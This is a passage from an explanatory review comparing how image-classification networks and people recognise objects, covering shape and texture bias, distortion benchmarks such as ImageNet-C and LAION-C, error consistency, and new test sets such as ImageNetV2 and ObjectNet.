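### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to prefer shape by making a second version of ImageNet, in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. A stylised lemur keeps roughly the outline of a lemur, but its brushstrokes don't predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs.

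Results from BagNets help explain why ordinary training doesn't produce a preference for shape. BagNets are modified networks that combine evidence from small image patches but can't use how the patches are arranged. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same design trained and tested on stylised images did so for only 10.0%. A network can thus classify much of ImageNet from small patches of texture, so minimising the training loss does little to make it learn more than that.

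Geirhos and colleagues call this reliance on texture a possible shortcut. The term fits less well here than when a classifier uses grass to recognize a cow, because wrinkled skin is a real property of elephants. But texture is unreliable when the elephant is a glass ornament or a drawing.

### Scrambled outlines and sawtooth edges

In the other study from late 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues showed AlexNet and VGG-19 photographs of 20 glass figurines. Neither network's first choice was ever right. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask". Both networks' first choices were also wrong for all 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 did much better on solid black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five for 20 out of 40. That number fell to seven when the silhouettes were white on black,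 and to nine when they were red on white.

The networks must have used some information about shape, since a black silhouette contains nothing else. Baker's group suspected that they used local pieces of the contour, such as the claw of a hammer, without registering how the pieces fit together. The group tested this on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most of the local curves. In the other they kept the outline but gave it a sawtooth edge.

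| Version of the silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in top five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The contrast is large, but it comes from six pictures and one network. The scoring also favours the network on the rearranged pictures, since a pile of violin parts is arguably not a violin. Participants pointed out that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of the things they named. The sawtooth edge removes the old local patterns but also adds a new one. VGG-19 often labelled these silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs, which suggests that it responded to the jagged edge as it would to fur.

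Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested the same idea on a set of animal silhouettes. They made what they call "Frankensteins", which keep each animal's local features but change how they are arranged. The change confused people but had little effect on the networks, so the networks' insensitivity to arrangement was not limited to the six original pictures.

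### How much of the texture preference comes from the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiments. Style transfer carries over colours and bits of contour along with the texture, so a "clock texture" contains pieces of clocks. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture category fills far more of the picture than the shape category. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

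The second objection looks important. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with golf-ball dimples, and left the background plain. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. The formula above gives a shape bias of 56%, compared with 17.2% for the similar VGG-16 on the style-transfer pictures. The 56% is based on only nine answers, because the other 31 first choices matched neither cue. But Geirhos's group also found a weaker texture preference when they filled silhouettes with texture.

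Much better evidence comes from a larger experiment by Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories from 12 directions and covered every view with each of 100 textures, which gave 120,000 pictures. They made two versions of this set, one with the shading and shadows that reveal an object's three-dimensional form and one with flat cut-outs. They tested two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and three copies of ResNet-50 with different training.

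| Pictures | Networks: matched the shape | Networks: matched the texture | Networks: mean shape bias | People asked for the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat cut-outs | 35% | 27% | 56% | 87% |
| with shading | 46% | 19% | 70% | 92% |

These networks preferred shape, on average, even without shading. The strong preference for texture in the 2018 figures came partly from how the pictures were made. The icons can't account for the human results here, because participants chose categories by pressing keys. Participants were also much worse at naming the texture of the cut-outs when asked, with an accuracy of 56%.

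The gap between people and networks doesn't depend on the fact that only people knew which cue to report. Even if every texture answer counted as correct, the networks would score only about 61% on the cut-outs, compared with 87% for people.

Cutler's group also found that shading helps people and networks differently. It didn't affect people's accuracy when an object was shown in a typical view, but raised it from 85% to 94% in less typical views, such as an elephant facing away. The networks' accuracy rose more in typical views (12 points) than in less typical ones (8 points). The researchers conclude that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while for networks it is one more surface pattern that resembles their training photographs.

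### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that a forced choice measures the wrong thing. A network may follow the texture in a conflict because the texture is more prominent, even if it would manage well without any texture. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy survived:

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened ÷ accuracy on the original photographs

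The researchers disturbed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall layout, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of written category names instead of icons.

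| Observer | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
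| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed, but little more than a quarter when the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid were shuffled. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling leaves nearly all the small-scale texture in place. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that a ResNet-50 simply counts small patches of texture. Burgert's group concludes that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

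Yet the columns can't be compared directly, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A harsher treatment will usually cause a bigger drop, whatever the network relies on. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) similarly objects that neither cue is ever fully removed, a limit that Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

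Comparisons down a column are safer because the people and networks saw the same pictures. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network therefore depended on surface detail much more than people do, so on this point the results support the claim that the study's title contradicts.

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle but mostly could not name Baker's scrambled silhouettes, probably because the tasks differed. A shuffled photograph of a cat still shows an ear, an eye and some fur, and participants had only 16 names to choose from. Baker's participants saw no surface detail and had to come up with the name themselves. Both results can be true because people use the overall outline when they need it but can often recognize an object without it.

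The cue a network relies on most varies with the subject matter of its training images. Burgert's group also trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and aerial images. The medical networks relied more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above.

### Is the preference built into convolutional networks?

In a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Kayyam, a researcher at the chip company BrainChip, argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. He says the first layers process only small areas of the picture, and pooling then discards the exact positions of the features they detect. Without those positions, a network has trouble representing a whole outline.

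One experiment used 28-by-28-pixel images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Either shape or texture was enough to tell the classes apart in training. When the textures were then swapped, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

Other network designs also favoured texture, including a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer and has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. The stripes and dots may just have been easier to learn than the shapes in this task. A convolutional network with fewer active units relied more on shape, which supports the claim that design matters, but the improvement didn't carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets of small images.

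Training can also change the behaviour of a single design. Training on stylised images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and modern training methods more than doubled the accuracy a ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Some of these methods cover up parts of the pictures, which may have prepared the network for shuffled ones. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's outputs without changing its mechanism, so the texture bias returns when the images change again.

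One result gives him some support. Cutler and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and stylised images together. On the flat cut-outs, 42% of its answers that matched either shape or texture matched texture, hardly less than the 44% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But the 81% figure comes from a network trained only on stylised images, so the mixture of training images may explain the difference just as well as the new test does.

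Cutler's group also retrained ViT to name the shapes in their pictures. Its accuracy on the shaded pictures rose from 62% to more than 95%, even when they adjusted only the weights of its last layer. This suggests that the earlier layers already held the information about shape and that the network had made too little use of it. The training and test pictures showed the same 100 objects, though, so the high accuracy is weak evidence of a general skill, as it was for the AlexNet that Alcorn's group trained on rendered objects.

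Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez found that feed-forward networks, which process a picture in one pass without feedback, could join small line fragments into an outline, according to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes*. This contradicts the claim that networks need feedback to assemble a contour. Doshi says that the networks could do this "in principle", which is weaker than saying that ordinary training makes them do it.

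### Recognition by overall shape alone

A study led by Biyu He of New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. The news agency dpa-AFX described it in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture without an outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but removed its overall outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the overall silhouette was the only cue.

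In a follow-up, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named a cat or a butterfly easily, but most networks gave labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". This is another cue conflict, and those labels describe the filling fairly well. The plain silhouettes are better evidence of a weakness in recognising shape because they contain no conflicting texture, although a solid black object on white is also unlike most training photographs.

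Broken outlines also test recognition by overall shape. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on highly fragmented pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. An earlier paper on the work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reports that people stayed accurate even when the edges were in many pieces, while most of the networks performed near chance.

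Some recent transformers use the arrangement of an object's parts, unlike the convolutional networks in the Frankenstein experiment. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. Both pictures in a pair are made from the same pieces, but in one arrangement they might show a wolf and in the other an elephant, so a classifier that ignores the arrangement can't get both right. A BagNet scored at chance, but DINOv2 and two relatives of CLIP, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, did well. When the researchers blocked the exchange of information between distant patches, these three models failed.

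In Cutler's experiment, the transformer ViT had the weakest texture preference of the five networks, and Swin, also a transformer, had the strongest. Either design or training data could explain the difference. Swin restricts the exchange of information between patches to small windows, at least in its early layers, and ViT's training set was about 300 times as large as Swin's.

The effect of training on captions is just as hard to isolate. CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, and He's team found that models trained on pictures and text were closer to people overall. That advantage disappeared when the test disturbed or isolated an object's overall form. DINOv2 did well on the anagrams without training on captions, so the ability doesn't require them. Neither Burgert's group nor Cutler's tested a chat model, so their figures can't be carried over to the chat models of late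 2026.

### Whether shape bias makes a classifier more robust

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that a preference for shape protects a classifier against distortion, because noise and bad weather spoil textures more than outlines. Their ResNet-50 trained on stylised images withstood most kinds of distortion better than an ordinary one, but not blur. The table gives the results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of distorted photographs, as standardised error scores, where lower is better.

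| Training images for ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.7 | 76.13% |
| stylised | 77.3 | 60.18% |
| ordinary and stylised | 69.3 | 74.59% |
| ordinary and stylised, then ordinary | 73.8 | 76.72% |

The network in the second row, with the shape bias of 81%, had a slightly higher average error than the ordinary network. Its much lower accuracy on undamaged photographs accounts for part of that error. Even so, the benefit on this benchmark came from training on both kinds of image. Besides changing the preference for shape, that training exposes the network to a far greater variety of surfaces, which could make it more robust whether or not it relies on outlines.

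Later work favours that second explanation. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues as evidence that stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite a 2024 study by Gavrikov and Keuper, in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised. Models that score well on the anagram test are more resistant to noise, but they also differ from the others in their training data and methods. To show that a preference for shape causes robustness, an experiment would have to change that preference without changing the variety of the training images.

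## Distorted images shown to machines and to people

Noise, blur and similar distortions make an object harder to see without changing the object, its pose or its surroundings. Researchers can increase them step by step and show the same pictures to people and to networks. In 2018, people were more accurate than networks in nearly all of these comparisons. The best recent models are at least as accurate as people on many distortions, but they tend to get different pictures wrong than people do.

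### Results from before 2020

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of image distortion. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, car or oven. Across 82,880 trials, people and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, and people did better on every other distortion. The networks also overused a few labels; ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every picture with strong noise a bottle.

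The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on but gained little, if anything, on most others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture scored only 11% to 14% on whichever noise the team had left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

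Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C as a standard test of this kind. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. Four more imitate weather or daylight, such as snow and fog, and the last four are digital effects such as pixelation and heavy file compression. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's:

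corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at the five levels ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The benchmark score is the average over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the accuracy each network lost to corruption, they found almost no difference between the two.

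All these networks were trained on ImageNet or part of it, so the results describe a generation of models whose training images contained little blur or noise.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency. Observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, they will agree by chance at this rate:

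expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Their error consistency depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Pictures that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
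|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains error consistency in terms of copying. For two equally accurate observers, a value of 0.375 would result if one copied the other's answer 37.5% of the time and otherwise answered independently.

Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer chose, and it is hard to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person gets 70% right and a network gets 90% right. Even if the person misses every picture the network misses, their error consistency is only 0.41. A network can therefore look less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

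In the 2020 study, sixteen ImageNet networks agreed with one another more than people did. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

### Ninety people and 52 models

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger comparison, with 17 sets of altered pictures, 90 people and 85,120 trials. As before, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Twelve sets used distortions such as noise, blur or rotation. The other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised pictures and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture from the previous section. The table shows five of the 52 models tested.

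| Model | Training images | Mean accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1.2 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | about 1.2 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Only the first two beat people on average, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review by Wichmann and Geirhos. It adds that no model came close to people on blurred pictures.

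Larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy, but they did not reliably make the models' errors more like people's. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy but a lower error consistency than ResNet-50. CLIP had the highest error consistency. Better labels are an unlikely explanation, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's answers was no more robust than an ordinary one. CLIP's training method wasn't enough by itself, since a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 also did poorly.

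Models of different designs mostly made similar errors. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and the quite different VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.68, while two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on stylised ones, had only 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. On silhouettes, however, the two figures were close, at 0.71 and 0.67.

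The overall averages combine two groups of image sets with different results. On twelve of the 17 sets, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. People did better on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, images with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred images. On these, more accurate models made more human-like errors. The measure may explain part of this difference, since the cap described above applies once a model is more accurate than people. CLIP may also have had an advantage on sketches, which are common on the web.

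Klein and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the difference between people and machines is probably real, but that many differences between models are too small to be statistically reliable. Even with 400 pictures, a single error consistency value has an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide, so a gap of 0.04, like the one between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, would mean little if it came from a single condition. The values in the table above are averages over many conditions, but the modest differences between them should still be interpreted with caution.

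### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C tests classifiers on distortions such as blur and noise, which are common in images on the web. A good score therefore no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar distortions. To address this, Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions, each with five levels of severity.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Weakest to strongest level |
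|---|---|---|
| mosaic | replaces every tile of a grid with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| glitched | shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 4 to 20 regions |
| vertical lines | redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |
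| geometric shapes | covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| stickers | covers the picture with small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |

The benchmark has more than 130,000 pictures in 16 broad classes. The team tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 pictures. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a class, with a bonus for good performance. In the table, EVA-G is the vision transformer with the highest overall score. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

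| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
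| stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

The ResNet-50 does worse than people, as it would have in 2018. EVA-G does much better than people on the last three distortions and about as well as the average person on the mosaic and glitched pictures. Both chat models do better than the average person overall, but they date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the chat models of late 2026 would do.

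Low scores could mean that the distortions had made the object unrecognizable. To check this, the researchers further trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
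| geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| none | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class, though not necessarily in the object itself. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and about 92% at the strongest, and Li's group suspects that models identify some of these pictures from the visible background. The experiment also shows again, as work in 2018 did, that networks can learn to handle almost any distortion they train on. It does not show whether this training would help with a seventh distortion.

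Error consistency between the models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on other pictures. The researchers conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human. The range suggests large differences between models and people, but only one person saw each picture, so consistency between two people could not be measured for comparison. The models' higher accuracy on several distortions also limits how high error consistency could be.

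### Measuring unfamiliarity by human difficulty

Xu and colleagues address the missing baseline by returning to the 2021 data, in which several people had seen the same pictures. They also wanted a common scale for distortions, because there is no obvious way to say how much blur equals a given amount of noise. Their scale uses the drop in human accuracy. They first convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. Then they calculate:

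score = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) ÷ spread of the logits without it

On undistorted pictures the logits averaged 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced everyone's accuracy to 80% (a logit of 1.39) would score about −2.7, and one that reduced it to 50% (a logit of 0) would score about −7.6.

The team used a statistical procedure to sort the 65 distortion conditions and the undistorted pictures into four groups. For each of 31 models, they then combined error consistency with a measure of how often the model and a person chose the same wrong label. They divided the result by the same combined measure for pairs of people, so a model would score 1 if its errors matched people's as closely as another person's did.

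| Regime | Human accuracy | Whose errors were most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| reference | close to normal | no ranking, because errors are rare |
| near | moderately reduced | vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| far | severely reduced | vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| extreme | at chance | no ranking, because people are guessing |

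No model came close to the level of agreement between people in either ranked regime. The reversal between the other two families is a good reason not to average over all levels of a distortion, as earlier studies did. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model design, because the vision-language models had much larger training sets than most of the others, and the group labelled vision transformers includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

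A distortion scale based on people also can't identify which images are unfamiliar to a model. People were not significantly worse at recognising photographs rotated by 90 degrees than upright ones. In the 2021 study, the same rotation cut accuracy by 50% in networks given strong adversarial training, the defence against computed changes like those made to the panda image.

### What "better than people" means here

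The human scores depend on the time allowed. Geirhos and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with longer. People named nearly all of the rotated objects described earlier only when they had no time limit. LAION-C's participants had 2.5 seconds, so its results are stronger evidence that models can outperform people, though some participants might still have done better with unlimited time.

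Having only 16 classes to choose from makes the task easier for both people and models. The vision transformer in the training experiment labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with 1,000 classes, but 99.8% with 16. A patch of sky or water can be enough to favour "bird" or "boat" over "chair". Observers also have to answer even when they can't make out anything, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can detect when its answer is a guess, an ability that would matter in a car.

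Li's group emphasises the best model and the best person for each distortion, but neither is the same across the whole test. Each student worked on two distortions, so about six people were tested on each one, compared with 58 models. Each person saw 300 pictures per distortion, few enough that luck alone can easily shift a score by three percentage points, so the best of six people will look slightly better than they are. Comparing EVA-G with the average person avoids both problems, and the model still does better on four of the six distortions.

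The selection of pictures can reverse a result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. That final reduction lowered recognition by 0.71 for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.14 for algorithms. When a machine's failures determined the crops instead, the network had the larger drop, which weakens the apparent conclusion that people depend on precise details that machines don't use. LAION-C has a milder version of this problem. Its designers chose distortions that troubled models and set the strongest levels so that either people or a particular vision transformer could only guess. An average over those levels partly reflects these choices.

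### Why models can beat people here and still fail on shape and pose

Models that outperform people on cluttered pictures can do badly on rotated objects and silhouettes, most likely because the distortions leave different information behind. Small areas of the original photograph remain intact between the stickers, and each square of the checkerboard keeps its pattern although its brightness has changed. A network can combine evidence from many such fragments. But a silhouette has no surface detail, and an unusual pose can hide the parts that normally identify an object.

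Most of the results fit this explanation. In the 2021 study, people kept their lead on silhouettes, sketches and blur, all of which remove fine surface detail. In LAION-C they did relatively well on the mosaic, which replaces all the local detail and keeps only the rough layout of colours. The glitched pictures fit less well, because people did as well as EVA-G even though the distortion moves parts of the object around. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by varying how much local detail survives while keeping the images equally hard for people.

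Viewing time explains some of the difference between people and models on rotated objects, but it can't explain the difference on silhouettes, where people beat the models after viewing an image for 200 milliseconds.

Robustness to distortion also seems partly separate from robustness to pose. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better than GPT-4o on the rotated objects but slightly worse on the distorted images in LAION-C. Among the older networks, however, Noisy Student was the best at both.

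## Surveys of many models on newly collected photographs

Most of the pictures that classifiers are used on are new photographs that nobody has distorted. Several groups have therefore collected new images of ImageNet's classes and run large numbers of existing models on them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the differences between such photographs and the original dataset natural distribution shifts, as opposed to synthetic ones made by editing existing pictures.

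### Building the test sets

The mildest test uses new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed ImageNet's collection method as closely as they could to make ImageNetV2. They took pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, and considered only uploads from around the same period. Online workers saw the pictures in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class, with at least ten workers judging each picture. The researchers then chose ten pictures per class that workers had selected about as often as ImageNet's own test photographs.

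*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varied how objects were photographed. The team paid people to photograph household objects at home. A program chose at random among 50 rotations, three camera angles and four rooms, and an animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object. Nearly 6,000 people submitted 95,824 pictures, of which the team kept 50,000. Despite the instructions, 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen. The dataset covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

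In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs that a network gets wrong. They downloaded labelled pictures from the web and deleted any that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or for which a network gave the right class a confidence above 0.15. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and the team picked 80 of them by hand. One surviving photograph shows a swimming alligator. Classifiers labelled other pictures of the same alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

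ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such images for ImageNet-R, where R stands for renditions such as cartoons, origami, tattoos, embroidery and toys. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google for black and white pictures with the phrase "sketch of" and each class name. ImageNet-R includes many of the same drawings, so good results on both are not independent evidence.

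| Test set | Images | What is new | Early result: ordinary accuracy, then accuracy on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | a repeat of the original collection | ResNet-152: 78.3%, then 67.0% |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | rotation, camera angle and room | six networks: 40 to 45 points lower |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | ResNet-50: about 90% or more, then 2.2% |
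| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | art, toys and other renditions | ResNet-50: 92.1%, then 36.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | black and white sketches | AlexNet: about 56%, then 12.0% |

People do much better than the models. Barbu and colleagues report that seven people named the objects in ObjectNet correctly about 95% of the time, and the ImageNet-A team estimated its own members' accuracy at about 90%. Both figures come from small, informal checks.

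### Why the repeat was harder

The ImageNetV2 result was the most surprising, because the new test set was meant to be nearly the same as the original. Chance can't explain the result, since accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures is precise to within about one percentage point.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones did. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, while PNASNet, one of the best models of 2018, fell by 10.7. The ranking of the models also stayed almost the same. This suggests that the drops did not come from researchers spending years adjusting their models to the same ImageNet test photographs, because the newest models had benefited most from that adjustment and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't exclude a kind of over-adjustment that affects every model equally.

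They found a better explanation in how they had picked the photographs. They made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, favouring pictures that more workers had selected. They also checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled pictures.

| Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
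| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

So a detail of how the photographs were selected changed average accuracy by about 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2020 that the first set was not a fair match for ImageNet, even though ImageNet's own photographs had a similar average share, 71%. Each picture's measured share depends partly on chance because it comes from only about ten judgements. A raw pool of Flickr results contains many doubtful pictures, so if seven out of ten workers selected both a new picture and an old one, the new picture is more likely to be a doubtful one that scored well by chance. After correcting for this, they estimated the drop at about 3.6 points, according to the ImageNet-R study by Hendrycks and colleagues.

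If the correction is right, most of the drop in accuracy came from comparing easier photographs with harder ones. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had time to study the photographs were about equally accurate on the original set and on ImageNetV2. Whatever made the new photographs harder therefore reduced the networks' accuracy more than it reduced people's.

### Filtering, labels and noise in the other sets

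ResNet-50's accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A is a poor measure of how often it fails on photographs, because the filter removed the ones it classified correctly. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed the filter, and the team kept one in a thousand of the photographs it originally downloaded.

The filter also affects comparisons between models. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among stronger models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Difficulty alone would not put the bend exactly at ResNet-50, the network used to choose the pictures.

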